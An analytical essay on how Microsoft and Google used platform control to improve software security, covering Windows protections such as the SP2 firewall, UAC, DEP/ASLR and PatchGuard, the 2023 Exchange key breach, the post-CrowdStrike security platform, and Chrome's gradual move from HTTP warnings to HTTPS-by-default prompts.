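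WannaCry, a worm that encrypted people's files and demanded payment, spread around the world in May 2017. It used a flaw in version 1 of SMB, the Windows file-sharing protocol that Schneier had used as his example of a service that bundled too many functions. Microsoft had patched supported versions of Windows two months before the attack. The flaw also affected Windows XP, so, like the animated cursor bug, it was in code older than the SDL. WannaCry shows how long old code can remain dangerous, but it is weak evidence about the code Microsoft wrote after 2004.

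A break-in at Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service for organisations, reflected worse on the company. When someone logs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a small file signed with a secret key, and the mail service opens the mailbox of whoever the token names. Anyone with the key can forge a token in another person's name.

In May 2023 a hacking group linked to the Chinese government used a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts. Microsoft had intended to retire the key in March 2021, but that year it stopped replacing keys by hand after a large outage, and it had not finished a system to replace them automatically. A separate flaw let tokens signed with this key open organisations' mailboxes, which gave the group access to essentially any Exchange Online account in the world. The group read the mail of more than 500 people at 22 organisations,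 including the US commerce secretary, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. These details come from the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel that investigated major cyber incidents for the US government.

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion, through an alert the department had set up on a log of mailbox access. Microsoft supplied that log only with a premium licence. British victims did not have it, which made it harder for their government to check what Microsoft told it. Schneier had asked Microsoft in 2002 to add strong auditing to all its products. The Board recommended that cloud providers supply such logs to every customer at no extra charge.

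The Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It found that other large cloud providers had protections Microsoft lacked. It also suggested that Microsoft consider putting security ahead of new cloud features until it had made substantial improvements, much as Gates had ordered in 2002. The findings concern how Microsoft ran a service more than how it wrote Windows, so they don't mean the gains of the 2000s were lost, but they show that the priority Gates gave to security had not lasted across the company.

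### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft began another company-wide security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, after this break-in and several others. It expanded the programme after the Board's report, according to Computer Weekly's *Microsoft shares progress on Secure Future Initiative*. Microsoft said the effort was equivalent to 34,000 engineers working full time for 11 months, according to Campus Technology's *Microsoft Announces Security Advancements* (2025). That is about 22 times the labour of the 2002 halt, if 8,500 people stopped development for two months. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* rejected Microsoft's claim that this was the largest such effort in history, because the company had not halted development of its main products as it did in 2002.

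One early change addressed the cause of the Exchange break-in. By September 2024 Microsoft said it was replacing its signing keys automatically and storing them in dedicated security hardware, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report*.

Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), the programme's fourth, says that three objectives have reached their targets, three are close and twelve have made significant progress. If the programme still has the 28 objectives it had in April 2025, ten fall into none of these groups. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that phishing-resistant login methods now protect 99.97 percent of the company's user and device pairs, and that 83 percent of the automated systems that build its software can no longer download components from unapproved sources. These percentages measure how widely Microsoft has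 applied its protections, and a company with excellent coverage can still leave a critical key unprotected.

Microsoft also describes Baseline Security Mode as a secure-by-default configuration for Microsoft 365, but it advises customers to "enable" it. The mode is therefore not a default, and many customers will probably never turn it on.

### What rests on Microsoft's word

Outsiders could count the published bulletins, and the Board investigated the Exchange break-in with help from Microsoft's customers and competitors. But the infection rates and the figures for the Secure Future Initiative come from Microsoft's own systems, and Microsoft's statements have not always been reliable. In September 2023 the company published a probable explanation of how the hackers got the key, soon realized it had no evidence for this, and did not correct the statement for more than six months.

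The claim that the SDL made Windows safer has some outside support. The US National Security Agency (NSA) evaluated Windows 7 and concluded that the SDL and the system's new security features had helped make it more secure, according to Route Fifty's *When software development produces a lemon, make lemonade*. The analysis was preliminary, and the NSA also cited a fall in published flaws, a measure with the same weaknesses as Microsoft's counts. In Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*, Lipner pointed to fuzz tests by the security researcher Dan Kaminsky that had found significantly fewer flaws. Such tests can be stronger evidence because an outsider can run the same corrupted files through old and new versions. Pescatore had doubts about bug counts, but he called Vista a major improvement over XP.

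None of this separates the effect of better development from that of protections such as ASLR, which make the remaining flaws harder to exploit. According to Silicon UK's *Microsoft's Trustworthy Computing*, Ron Gula, the head of the security company Tenable, said such protections and regular updates made attacks on Windows take more time and effort. He added that many attackers had moved on to web applications, whose developers generally did not think about security.

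## How did Windows make other companies' software change?

Attackers who find Windows hard to break into can attack the programs that run on it instead. By 2010 the security firm Secunia thought this was happening, and it put much of the blame on other software makers for neglecting protections that Microsoft had built into Windows for them (The Register, 2010).

Microsoft could tell its own engineers to stop writing features for two months, but it had no such authority over other companies, from Adobe and Symantec to small accounting software firms. It could still influence their software because their programs had to run on Windows, and Microsoft decided what Windows let a program do. From 2004 it used that power several times, with varying force.

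### A firewall that came switched on

A firewall blocks network traffic that breaks a set of rules. Windows XP had one from the start, but it was off by default. Microsoft said in *Improving Resiliency with Windows XP Service Pack 2* that people often ignored security features out of fear that "something might break", so it was now switching many of them on itself. Service Pack 2, a free update released in August 2004, turned the firewall on for every connection, including dial-up and wireless. It also added a pop-up blocker to Internet Explorer and let Outlook Express block the hidden images that tell a sender when someone has opened an email, according to CISA's *Security Improvements in Windows XP Service Pack 2* (2004).

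The firewall let almost all outgoing traffic through but dropped incoming traffic that the computer had not requested. Web pages still loaded because the browser had requested them, while a worm like Blaster, which tried one computer after another, got no answer. But the firewall also blocked traffic that some legitimate programs needed, because it could not distinguish that traffic from a worm's. If two friends played a game over the internet and one of them hosted it, the host's computer had to wait for the other player's computer to make contact, and the firewall dropped that contact.

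Windows XP Service Pack 2 broke nearly 100 commercial programs, according to Bekker (2004) in *Microsoft Doubles Delay Period for XP SP2 Tool*. IT World Canada's *Microsoft details XP SP2 conflicts* noted that Microsoft's list of affected software included several Microsoft products and Symantec's antivirus program for companies. Users could usually get a program working again by adding a firewall exception, but Microsoft's *Troubleshooting Windows Firewall settings in Windows XP Service Pack 2* told developers that changing the program was the better solution.

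Businesses were nervous about installing SP2. The research firm AssetMetrix checked how many company computers had any of about 60 programs that needed some modification to work with it. It expected problems on 10.3 percent of PCs running XP, and analysts thought the true figure was probably higher, according to TechNewsWorld's *Companies Moving Cautiously on Microsoft's SP2 Update*. CRN's *SP2 Said To Cause Problems In 10 Percent of Windows XP PCs* reported that firms with fewer than 100 XP machines could expect problems on 11.9 percent of them, compared with 6.2 percent at larger firms.

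Microsoft gave administrators a tool that blocked automatic downloads of the service pack. The block was originally set to last 120 days from 16 August 2004, but in September Microsoft extended it to 240 days, until 12 April 2005.

Microsoft said that less than 1 percent of business users of XP were using its tool to block Service Pack 2, according to *Quiet Expected After End to SP2 Blocking Tool* (Myser, 2005). Yet when AssetMetrix studied 251 North American companies with more than 136,000 PCs that spring, only 24 percent of their XP desktops had the service pack, according to *Slow Corporate Rollout for Windows XP SP2* (Redmond Channel Partner, 2005). The two figures are compatible because larger companies mostly distributed updates with their own software, so they could wait as long as they liked without Microsoft's tool. Even after the deadline, a user could decline the licence agreement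 and stay on the old version.

Microsoft never forced the service pack on companies, but it could count on most home users to take what Windows offered them. A developer with many home customers therefore had to deal with the firewall whatever companies did. AssetMetrix measured how many computers had the service pack, but not how many developers fixed their programs and how many just told customers to let the programs through the firewall.

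### A prompt designed to annoy

User Account Control (UAC), which came with Windows Vista, provides much better numbers on what developers did.

Windows had long offered administrator accounts, which could change anything on the computer, and standard accounts, which could not change the system itself. Ben Fathi, the vice president in charge of the core of Windows, reported in *User Account Control*, a 2008 post on Microsoft's *Engineering Windows 7* blog, that outside large companies and families using parental controls, 75 percent of computers had just one account, with full administrator rights. Any program those people ran, including malware, could therefore change anything too. Developers also worked on administrator accounts and often didn't notice that their programs needed those rights, so many programs failed on standard accounts.

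In Vista, a person who logs in as an administrator gets two tokens, or records of what a program may do: one with a standard user's rights and one with full rights. Programs start with the standard token. When a program needs to change the system, Windows switches to a protected screen, which other programs cannot imitate or click on, and asks the person to approve. If they do, the program gets the full token. On a standard account, Windows asks for an administrator's password instead. Some old programs ran without a prompt because Windows silently redirected their writes from protected folders to a private copy.

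Suppose a small company sells a photo editor that checks for updates each time it starts and overwrites its own files in a protected folder. Customers don't notice this on Windows XP, but on Vista they have to approve a prompt naming the program every time they open it. Some complain, and others buy a different editor. The company can fix this in a few days by moving the updating into a separate program that runs only when there is an update to install. Microsoft has not required this, and the old version still works, but the company now has a commercial reason to make its software need fewer rights.

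Microsoft meant UAC to push developers to change their software. David Cross, a manager on the team that developed it, told the RSA security conference in 2008 that "the reason we put UAC into the platform was to annoy users", and added that he was serious. He said Microsoft wanted people to stop running as administrators and developers to stop requiring it, and needed "a heavy hammer" to change the ecosystem (CRN's *Microsoft Exec* (2008)).

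Fathi published figures from customers who had agreed to send Microsoft data about how they used Windows:

| Measure | Vista's early months | Later (Service Pack 1 or August 2008) |
|---|---|---|
| Different programs and tasks causing prompts | 775,312 | 168,149 |
| Sessions with at least one prompt | 50% | 33% |
| Windows' own components among the 50 most frequent causes | 17 | 29 |
| Prompts that home administrators approved | 89% | 91% |

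The number of programs causing prompts fell by 78 percent, but changes by developers don't account for all of that. People install a lot of software on a new computer and less later, and each installer counted as a separate program, so the figure would have fallen somewhat even if no developer had changed anything. Fathi acknowledged this effect for the share of sessions with prompts. The third row is stronger evidence that developers changed their software. Microsoft had reduced the prompts from Windows itself in Service Pack 1, yet Windows' components took up more of the top 50 than before, so programs from other companies must have dropped out faster, from 33 places to 21.

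UAC was much less effective as a warning. In a laboratory study, only 13 percent of participants could say specifically why they were seeing a prompt, and some did not remember seeing one. Someone who approves nine prompts in ten will probably approve a malicious one too. Fathi worried that people were approving prompts out of habit, and conceded that many would call this "entirely predictable".

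The UAC prompt could put pressure on developers by irritating users, even without protecting those users. But the irritation also hurt Microsoft. Windows itself caused about 40 percent of prompts, and to customers who clicked through them all day, they looked like a fault in Vista. Even so, Microsoft's data showed that 88 percent of Vista users left UAC on, perhaps partly because the setting was hard to find, as Fathi admitted.

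Microsoft softened UAC in Windows 7. By default, it no longer asked for approval when people changed Windows' own settings, but still asked when a program tried to change the computer, according to Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)*. The company expected 29 percent fewer prompts, Computerworld's *Windows 7 will nag users 29% less often, Microsoft claims* reported. It also redesigned the prompts, and in tests 83 percent of participants could now explain why they had appeared. The new default was unfair to other developers because it spared Microsoft's own software more than theirs, but it removed many of the prompts users found most pointless while keeping most of the pressure on those developers.

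### Protections that developers could decline

Two other protections caused almost no annoyance, and many developers ignored them.

In the photo viewer described earlier, an attacker could hide code in an overlong title. Data Execution Prevention (DEP) marks the memory that holds the title as data, and the processor will not run anything stored there. The attacker can get around this by making the viewer jump to pieces of its own code that together do what the attacker wants. This requires knowing where those pieces are, and ASLR shuffles their locations. Each protection is fairly weak without the other. Microsoft's *On the effectiveness of DEP and ASLR* (2010) said that the two together were very effective against the attacks then in circulation, though attackers had already beaten both in browsers and in other companies' programs. Microsoft knew of no remote attack that had beaten both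 in the services built into Windows.

Some older programs would crash under either protection, so software makers had to tell Windows that their programs were compatible. For most, this meant setting an option when they built the program, which Secunia called "usually trivial". In 2010, Secunia examined 16 of the most popular programs from companies other than Microsoft and found that half used neither protection, according to Dark Reading's *Popular Windows Apps Reject Microsoft Security Features* (2010). The eight were Java, QuickTime, VLC, OpenOffice, Picasa, Foxit Reader, Winamp and RealPlayer, several of them from large companies. Thomas Kristensen of Secunia thought that big vendors, who often received reports of flaws, should have been the most motivated, and feared that smaller ones would be worse, according to iTnews' *Third-party apps failing to use Windows security features*.

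The publicity had some effect. When the journalist Brian Krebs contacted all eight makers, VLC's maker said its newest version already used both protections, and Foxit and Google promised them in future releases (Krebs on Security's *Top Apps Largely Forgo Windows Security Protections* (2010)). One antivirus company told Krebs that the two protections might suit "more basic applications" but were insufficient for its own. Symantec said that its Norton product supported DEP, but when Krebs checked, he found it was not turned on (Krebs on Security (2010)).

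Microsoft's own survey of 41 popular programs found that most used DEP, about a third used ASLR, and 70 percent of browser plug-ins lacked ASLR, according to Dark Reading's *Most Windows Applications Use Microsoft's DEP*. The plug-in figure was the most worrying because a plug-in, such as a video player, loads into the browser's own memory. If it always loads at the same address, an attacker knows where to find usable code, even if the browser has randomized the location of everything else. Secunia made the same point about programs that used ASLR for only some of their parts.

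Enabling ASLR took very little effort, so effort cannot be the main reason that developers held back. Customers could not complain that a program lacked ASLR, because it looked and behaved exactly like one that had it. Anderson described this problem using Akerlof's example of used cars. UAC required much more work from developers, who sometimes had to redesign their programs, but they responded faster because customers saw a prompt each time a program needed administrator rights.

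Microsoft eventually took away some of the choice. On 64-bit Windows, 64-bit programs always run with DEP, whether or not their developers want it. This could break few old programs, because developers had to rebuild their software for 64-bit Windows anyway. Windows 8 let a program force ASLR on everything that loaded into it, and Internet Explorer 10 used this to move plug-ins whose makers had never set the option. Microsoft's programming tools also began to turn on both protections by default for new programs.

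### The locked kernel

The move to 64 bits also let Microsoft close off part of Windows that security companies had been relying on.

The kernel is the core of an operating system, with complete control over the computer. To open a file, a program sends a request to the kernel, which looks up the address of the right code in a table. Antivirus companies replaced addresses in that table with addresses of their own code, so that every request passed through the antivirus program first. Malware authors used the same trick to hide their files. Microsoft had never supported either use, and it could not easily block one while allowing the other.

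Kernel Patch Protection, also known as PatchGuard, checks the table and other sensitive parts of the kernel and shuts the computer down if something has altered them. Microsoft applied it only to 64-bit versions of Windows. eWeek explained that Microsoft had left it out of the 32-bit versions for the sake of companies such as McAfee, whose products depended on altering the kernel. The 64-bit version had few users then, so the change could disrupt less existing software.

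In the autumn of 2006, as Vista approached release, Symantec and McAfee objected that its security dashboard overrode theirs, that a new startup screen invited people to sign up for Microsoft's own antivirus service, and that PatchGuard disabled some of their methods of fighting malware, according to InformationWeek's *McAfee, Symantec Hit Back Against Changes To Windows*. McAfee took out a full-page advertisement in the *Financial Times* (Virus Bulletin's *McAfee joins Vista battle* (2006)).

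Symantec insisted that it did not want Microsoft to remove PatchGuard, and described its contact with European regulators as "a dialogue, not a complaint", according to Mail & Guardian's *Antivirus vendors raise threats over Vista in Europe* (2006). But the European Commission had ruled in 2004 that Microsoft had abused its monopoly, and it had warned the company not to shut rivals out of the security market (Redmond Channel Partner's *Symantec to EU Microsoft Trying To Shut Out Security Rivals* (2006)).

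Microsoft promised that October to give security companies the same kind of access to the 64-bit kernel as they had in older versions of Windows. McAfee replied that it had received nothing, according to CDRinfo. In the end Microsoft kept PatchGuard and built official interfaces that gave security products the information they needed. It included these interfaces in Vista's first service pack in 2008.

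The complaints had some merit, since Microsoft was restricting its competitors' products while launching one of its own. The rule protected customers but also gave Microsoft a commercial advantage, and nobody outside the company could be sure how much each had influenced the decision. Symantec and McAfee would have had a much weaker case to take to a competition regulator if Microsoft had not sold antivirus software.

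### Macros from the internet

Microsoft was also slow to act against a danger in its own Office programs. Companies use macros, which are small programs inside documents, for work such as invoices and budgets. Criminals emailed documents whose macros installed malware, and for years Office only showed a yellow bar with a button to enable the content. The criminals often added text telling the reader to press the button, perhaps claiming that an invoice would not display otherwise.

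In February 2022 Microsoft announced that Word, Excel and three other Office programs would block macros in files from the internet by default. Windows attaches a hidden label to files that arrive through a browser or by email, and Office would check for it. The new red warning bar had no button to enable macros. To run one, a user had to save the file, open its properties and remove the label, though an administrator could exempt trusted locations for a whole company. These extra steps are enough trouble to make many people stop and think, and a criminal has to talk the victim through them.

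The change began reaching users in April, but in early July some of them noticed the old yellow bar had returned. Microsoft had reversed the change in response to feedback but confirmed this only after customers asked. Security researchers were dismayed. Microsoft said the reversal was temporary, rewrote its instructions for users and administrators, and started blocking macros again later that month.

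The companies that complained in July were Microsoft's paying customers, whose working spreadsheets had suddenly stopped. The people the block would have protected from malware did not know who they were, so a vendor will hear far more from the customers whose files broke than from them, however many of them there are. Some criminals also got around the block by using disk images and shortcut files.

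### After the CrowdStrike outage

PatchGuard had stopped security companies from altering Microsoft's kernel code, but they could still load their own code into the kernel as drivers, and most did. On 19 July 2024 one of them, CrowdStrike, sent out a faulty update to its malware-detection data, which caused an error in its driver. Because the driver ran in the kernel, the error crashed the whole computer, and the affected computers crashed again each time they restarted. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, according to OKdiario's *En 2024 un fallo de CrowdStrike afectó a 8,5 millones de equipos* (2026). Many belonged to organisations that provide critical services.

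Microsoft met the security companies that September and began to build an alternative. Some of them got a private preview in July 2025. The alternative, the Windows endpoint security platform, became generally available on 17 November 2026, according to Microsoft's *What's next* (2026). Windows itself now monitors files, processes and the registry (its database of settings) and sends relevant events to the security product, which can request that Windows block anything it identifies as dangerous. The product runs outside the kernel, like any other program, so Windows should keep running if the product fails.

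Eight products have dates for adopting the platform. Bitdefender's free antivirus and Sophos are due in the last quarter of 2026, and the rest in the first half of 2027. Microsoft's own Defender is in the later group, with only a preview in the first quarter of 2027. This puts Microsoft in a better position than in 2006, when rivals could say it was imposing a restriction on them that helped its own product.

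But the platform is not compulsory. Microsoft has not banned security drivers from the kernel, as IlSoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11* pointed out, and CrowdStrike says it will use the platform to "augment" its kernel protection, which suggests its driver will stay. ESET supported the plan on condition that it did not weaken security or limit customers' choice of products, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Boosts Device Security Windows Resiliency Initiative*. The platform makes security companies more dependent on Microsoft, since through it they see only the events Windows reports.

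Microsoft sets requirements for how its partners test and release updates. Those that fall short lose their partner status and the access that comes with it, the Microsoft executive David Weston told CRN in *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates*. Careless updates caused the 2024 outage, so these requirements may matter as much as the new platform.

Microsoft has been firmer with drivers in general. It checks new drivers for malware and compatibility before signing them, but Windows still trusted drivers signed under an older scheme from the early 2000s. The April 2026 security update ended that trust by default, according to Microsoft's *The Windows Driver Policy*. The check would probably not have prevented the CrowdStrike outage, which began with a data file rather than a new driver.

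Microsoft now wants to apply a similar rule to ordinary programs. In February 2026 it announced that Windows would move towards running only properly signed applications, services and drivers by default, and that it would ask users before a program could reach their files, camera or microphone (Help Net Security's *Microsoft tightens Windows security with app transparency and user consent* (2026)). Users and administrators will be able to approve exceptions, and Microsoft promises to introduce the changes in phases. If it goes through with them, unsigned programs will face what the photo editor faced in Vista, though Microsoft has since learned how much its customers dislike permission prompts.

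### Copying the SDL

Windows could make a program ask for permission, but it could not check whether anyone had reviewed the program's code. Microsoft hoped that other companies would copy the SDL voluntarily, so it published the process and gave away some of the tools, including one for threat modelling. Adobe, Cisco and others set up their own security lifecycles with much the same stages.

It is hard to say how many companies followed Microsoft, or how seriously. The Building Security In Maturity Model, a survey that began in 2008, interviews companies about what their software security teams do and has found many of the SDL's practices in use, such as code analysis and security training. But companies volunteer for the survey, and those with stronger security programs are more likely to take part. Many of the practices were also older than the SDL, so a company that trains its developers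 may have got the idea elsewhere.

Outsiders can check a few of the SDL's requirements, because a program's file records whether it uses DEP and ASLR. The SDL required both protections in Microsoft's own products. In Microsoft's survey of 41 popular programs, published in a progress report on the SDL, about two thirds did not use ASLR, so their makers had not adopted the whole process by then. The test became less useful once programming tools turned the protections on automatically, since a program may now have both even if its developer has never heard of the SDL.

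## How did Chrome turn HTTPS from an option into an expectation?

Google had less contact with website owners than Microsoft had with the companies that wrote Windows programs, because site owners do not build anything for Chrome or sign anything with Google. But Chrome controls what visitors see around a page, which browser functions the page can use and whether it opens. Between 2014 and 2026 Google used all three controls to push owners from HTTP to HTTPS, though it began with a milder measure from another part of its business.

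### A nudge from the search engine

On 7 August 2014 Google announced that its search engine would start to favour HTTPS sites. *HTTPS as a ranking signal* (2014) called this "a very lightweight signal". It affected fewer than 1 percent of searches worldwide and counted for less than the quality of a site's content. Google wanted to give site owners time to switch to HTTPS and said it might strengthen the signal later.

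Ranking slightly higher in an occasional search would have been worth very little to a site like the hobby shop in the earlier example. But owners could tell from the announcement that Google meant to push sites toward HTTPS.

### The proposal of December 2014

Four months later Chris Palmer of the Chrome security team posted a plan to several mailing lists for browser and web developers. At the time, browsers warned people about faults in an HTTPS connection, such as an invalid certificate, but not about HTTP pages, which had no encryption at all.

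In Palmer (2014), *Proposal*, the Chrome team suggested that all browsers gradually start marking HTTP pages as non-secure, either on fixed dates or when HTTPS reached certain shares of people's browsing. For example, a browser might mark HTTP pages as "dubious" once HTTPS passed 65 percent and "non-secure" at 75 percent, then stop marking HTTPS pages at 85 percent, because by then security would be normal. The team offered these numbers only for discussion, but Google later tied each stronger warning to the growth of HTTPS.

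By June 2015, an experimental Chrome setting let people apply either mark. Text/Plain's *Unsecure Content* (2015) criticized both icons because each included a lock, which suggested that the site was at least partly secure.

### Features that need HTTPS

While HTTP was still common, Google could withhold features from HTTP sites without alarming visitors. The Chromium Blog (2016) listed several features that worked only over HTTPS. Some were new, such as push notifications and service workers (scripts that a site stores in the browser so that it can work offline). Others, including location and card autofill, already existed, but Google considered them too powerful for HTTP.

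Suppose a visitor lets a weather site see her location. If the site uses HTTP, anyone on the path between them can add a script to the page. The script can read her location too, because she gave permission to the site and the browser cannot check which parts of the page came from it. A service worker on an HTTP site would be even more dangerous, because one planted by an attacker over a café's Wi-Fi could stay in her browser after she went home.

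This gave owners of ambitious sites a reason other than fear to encrypt, but an owner who only wanted to publish opening hours lost nothing by staying on HTTP.

### From labels to a question

In September 2016, when HTTPS had recently passed half of Chrome's desktop page loads, Google announced the first label for ordinary users in *Moving towards a more secure web* (2016). The label would appear first on pages that asked for passwords or card numbers, where an eavesdropper had the most to gain. The dates up to 2018 in this table come from *Marking HTTP As Non-Secure*, by Chromium, the open-source project on which Google builds Chrome.

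| Date | Chrome version | Change |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | 56 | "Not secure" appears on HTTP pages that ask for passwords or card numbers |
| October 2017 | 62 | The label also appears when someone types anything into an HTTP page, and on every HTTP page in Incognito mode |
| July 2018 | 68 | The label appears on all HTTP pages |
| September 2018 | 69 | The word "Secure" disappears from HTTPS pages |
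| October 2018 | 70 | The label turns red when someone types into an HTTP page |
| April 2021 | 90 | Chrome tries HTTPS first when someone types an address without a prefix |
| 2022 | | People can choose to have Chrome ask before it opens any HTTP site |
| September 2023 | 117 | A neutral settings icon replaces the lock on HTTPS pages |
| April 2026 | 147 | Chrome asks by default for users of Enhanced Safe Browsing |
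| September 2026 | 154 | Chrome begins asking by default for everyone |

Google justified the second step by saying that anything people type should be private, and that people using Incognito mode probably expect more privacy than HTTP can give them. Google also reported in *Next Steps Toward More Connection Security* (2017) that the share of desktop visits to HTTP pages with password or card forms had fallen 23 percent since the first label, though some of that drop would have happened anyway.

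In February 2018, Google announced that Chrome would label every HTTP page. HTTPS then protected more than 68 percent of Chrome traffic on Android and Windows and more than 78 percent on Macs and Chrome OS, according to Google's *A secure web is here to stay* (2018). The lower figure was just above the 65 percent at which the 2014 proposal had suggested a mild warning, and the new label was also mild, in grey letters. Emily Schechter, the product manager for Chrome security, wrote on Google's blog that HTTP use had previously been too high to put a strong red warning on every HTTP page, SecurityWeek reported. Even in October 2018, Chrome showed the red warning only when someone typed on an HTTP page.

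The removal of "Secure" was more controversial. In Chromium Blog's *Evolving Chrome's security indicators* (2018), Google argued that people should be able to assume the web is safe and see a mark only when something is wrong. VentureBeat's reporter (2018) called the removal "an odd decision" because the green word was reassuring just before logging in or entering a card number. The SSL Store, a certificate seller, supported the removal in *Google will remove the "Secure" indicator in September*, because phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, could also get certificates, and Chrome had been displaying "Secure" beside them. The lock that remained in 2018 had a weaker form of the same problem, and Google already planned to remove it eventually, according to 9to5Google.

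### What people notice

Palmer's team supported its plan with research showing that people do not notice when a security sign is missing. The proposal cited *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, an experiment in which 67 bank customers did ordinary online banking tasks. When the researchers removed the signs of HTTPS from the login page, no participant withheld a password. If a missing lock does not worry people, a browser has to mark unprotected pages.

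According to Cloudflare's *HTTPS or bust*, Google researcher Adriana Porter Felt and her colleagues presented a paper in June 2016 proposing three new security indicators, including the words "Not secure", and Chrome adopted them.

People may overlook a warning label or stop noticing it over time. Google acknowledged in 2016 that users "become blind to warnings that occur too frequently", which is why it started with a small group of pages. A decade later, its engineers listed this tendency to overlook labels as one reason for replacing them with a question. Even if visitors ignored a label, it could still worry the site's owner, who would see it on every page of the site. UAC's prompts similarly put pressure on developers, although few users could explain them.

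### Why a label comes too late

Suppose someone in a café follows an old http:// link to the local newspaper. The request leaves her laptop unencrypted, and an attacker on the Wi-Fi answers it with a page containing malicious code. Chrome loads the page and shows "Not secure" in the address bar. Even if she notices immediately and closes the tab, the attacker already knows which article she wanted and has delivered the code.

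Often she would see no label, because many HTTPS sites still answer HTTP requests by redirecting the visitor to the HTTPS address. The first request travels unencrypted, but it is over in a fraction of a second and the address bar then shows a normal HTTPS site. An attacker who intercepts that request can send the visitor somewhere else. Thompson, Acer and colleagues noted in *HTTPS by default* (2025) that software for hijacking connections this way is easy to get, and that attackers had used insecure HTTP to compromise people's devices in a targeted attack. They added that an attacker needs only one such request, so a visitor whose browsing is 98 percent encrypted is still exposed.

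The label can tell people that they have been exposed but gives them no chance to avoid it. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as the label's most serious weakness.

Google therefore changed Chrome to try HTTPS first, from April 2021 for typed addresses and later for links. The optional setting of 2022, Always Use Secure Connections, also made Chrome ask for permission before falling back to HTTP. In August 2023 Google turned it on for members of its Advanced Protection Program, who had asked for its strongest protection. Google said its "ultimate goal" was to turn the setting on for everyone, according to *Google Chrome moving towards HTTPS by default*. That autumn Chrome began to warn people who downloaded high-risk types of file over HTTP, though they could still go ahead (9to5Google (2023)).

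Palmer had not expected Chrome to go this far. When a developer asked him in 2014 whether Chrome would ever put a full-page warning in front of HTTP sites, he said there was no current plan to do so and added, "I kind of doubt that it will be a good idea, but who knows".

In April 2026, Chrome 147 turned the setting on for the more than one billion people who had chosen Enhanced Safe Browsing, an optional mode with extra protection against dangerous sites. Chrome 154, released on 22 September, turned it on by default, according to IT之家's *谷歌 Chrome 154 浏览器发布*. On 21 October, Google announced that all users now had it.

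### The question Chrome asks

Suppose a reader clicks an http:// link to the hobby shop, which still has no certificate. Chrome first tries to connect over HTTPS. If that had worked, the page would have opened as usual. Here it fails, so Chrome stops before sending anything over HTTP and warns her that the site does not support a secure connection and that attackers could see or change what she sends and receives. She can continue to the site or go back.

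If she continues, Chrome remembers her choice for 15 days and restarts the count each time she returns, according to Chromium's *Adapting your website for Chrome's "Ask-before-HTTP" warning*. A customer who visits the shop every week will probably see the warning only once, while someone who visits once a month will see it every time.

An HTTPS attempt can also fail because the attacker in the café is blocking the encrypted connection to a newspaper that supports HTTPS, hoping that Chrome will fall back to HTTP. Chrome then asks the reader about a site it never asked about before. The question is most useful in this case, but the message is the same as for the harmless hobby shop, so she has to work out for herself that something is wrong.

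A site can spare its visitors that decision through HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS), which tells browsers to connect to it only over HTTPS. If the connection fails, Chrome then shows an error page and does not offer HTTP. It does the same when someone types an address beginning with https://.

Chrome may ask even about sites that already use HTTPS. An owner may have set up encryption for www.example.com but not for example.com, which only redirects visitors to the longer address. Anyone who types the shorter address gets the question because that first connection is insecure. To prevent this, the owner must encrypt every address in the redirect chain, including any that an outside company uses to count clicks.

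Chrome does not prompt users about local addresses, such as 192.168.0.1, where many people find their home router's settings page. A certificate authority cannot issue a certificate for that address because many routers share it, so there is no single owner to verify. The same is true of one-word names like intranet/ on a company's network. These connections are also less risky, though not safe, because an attacker would have to be on the same local network to interfere with them.

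This exemption prevents a large share of the warnings, because local addresses are the largest source of the remaining HTTP traffic. Thompson and colleagues calculated that leaving them out raised the HTTPS share from 84 to nearly 97 percent on Linux and from 95 to 98 percent on Windows. ITmedia's *Chromeで「HTTPサイトにつなぐと警告」が標準に* told administrators that an old company system with an ordinary domain name can still trigger the warning. Administrators can exempt particular sites for their staff, and home users can switch the setting off.

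### Keeping the question rare

In 2015, Chrome could not have asked users for permission before loading HTTP sites, because only 30 to 45 percent of its page loads used HTTPS. Even if Chrome had remembered every answer, it would have asked so often that users would soon have clicked through without reading, as many Vista users did with UAC.

The HTTPS share reached 95 to 99 percent by about 2020, then roughly levelled off. Thompson and colleagues concluded that if Google did nothing, the remaining risk would persist indefinitely. They also thought that a warning on every HTTP page would still be too disruptive, since a person would see two warnings a day if one page in 50 triggered one. The two-week memory and the exemption for local addresses were meant to reduce that number.

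Google tested this in Chrome 141 by turning the setting on for a small percentage of users. The median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and the 95th-percentile user saw fewer than three. During such trials, Google also contacted some of the companies responsible for the most HTTP traffic. Many of them used HTTP only to redirect visitors to an HTTPS site, and had never looked into it because visitors could not see the redirect.

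During the early rollout in 2026, nearly 95 percent of desktop users saw no warnings in a given week, and fewer than 1 percent saw three or more. Warnings were even rarer on phones, according to Help Net Security's *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt*. Warnings seem to have become less common since the trial, but it is hard to tell by how much because the trial figures are only upper limits.

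These figures come from Google and measure how often the question appears. They do not show how many people turn back when they see it, which matters just as much. Chrome's question has a better chance than UAC's prompts of making people think, because they will rarely have seen it before, but this does not prove that it works better.

Averages also don't show which users are most affected. Chrome has well over a billion users, so fewer than 1 percent can still mean millions of people. They are probably people who often visit old or obscure sites, such as local historians, and they may get used to clicking "Continue".

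### Safari, Firefox and Edge

Safari, Firefox and Edge also try HTTPS before HTTP, and all three have an optional mode that warns people before falling back to HTTP. Google says Chrome is the first browser to turn such a warning on by default for all its users, and hopes the others will follow. Until they do, a site owner annoyed by the warning can tell visitors to use another browser, but few are likely to switch because most do not see the warning in a typical week.

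### Objections and replies

Many of the objections to Google's plan appeared within two days of Palmer's message. One participant asked why he should put a certificate on a static page that only described his company. Another developer, Domenic Denicola, replied that without one, someone on the network could change the page to say bad things about the company, and visitors would never know. Palmer added that a browser cannot tell whether a page is about cats or an illness, so it should report how the page was delivered and let people decide whether that matters.

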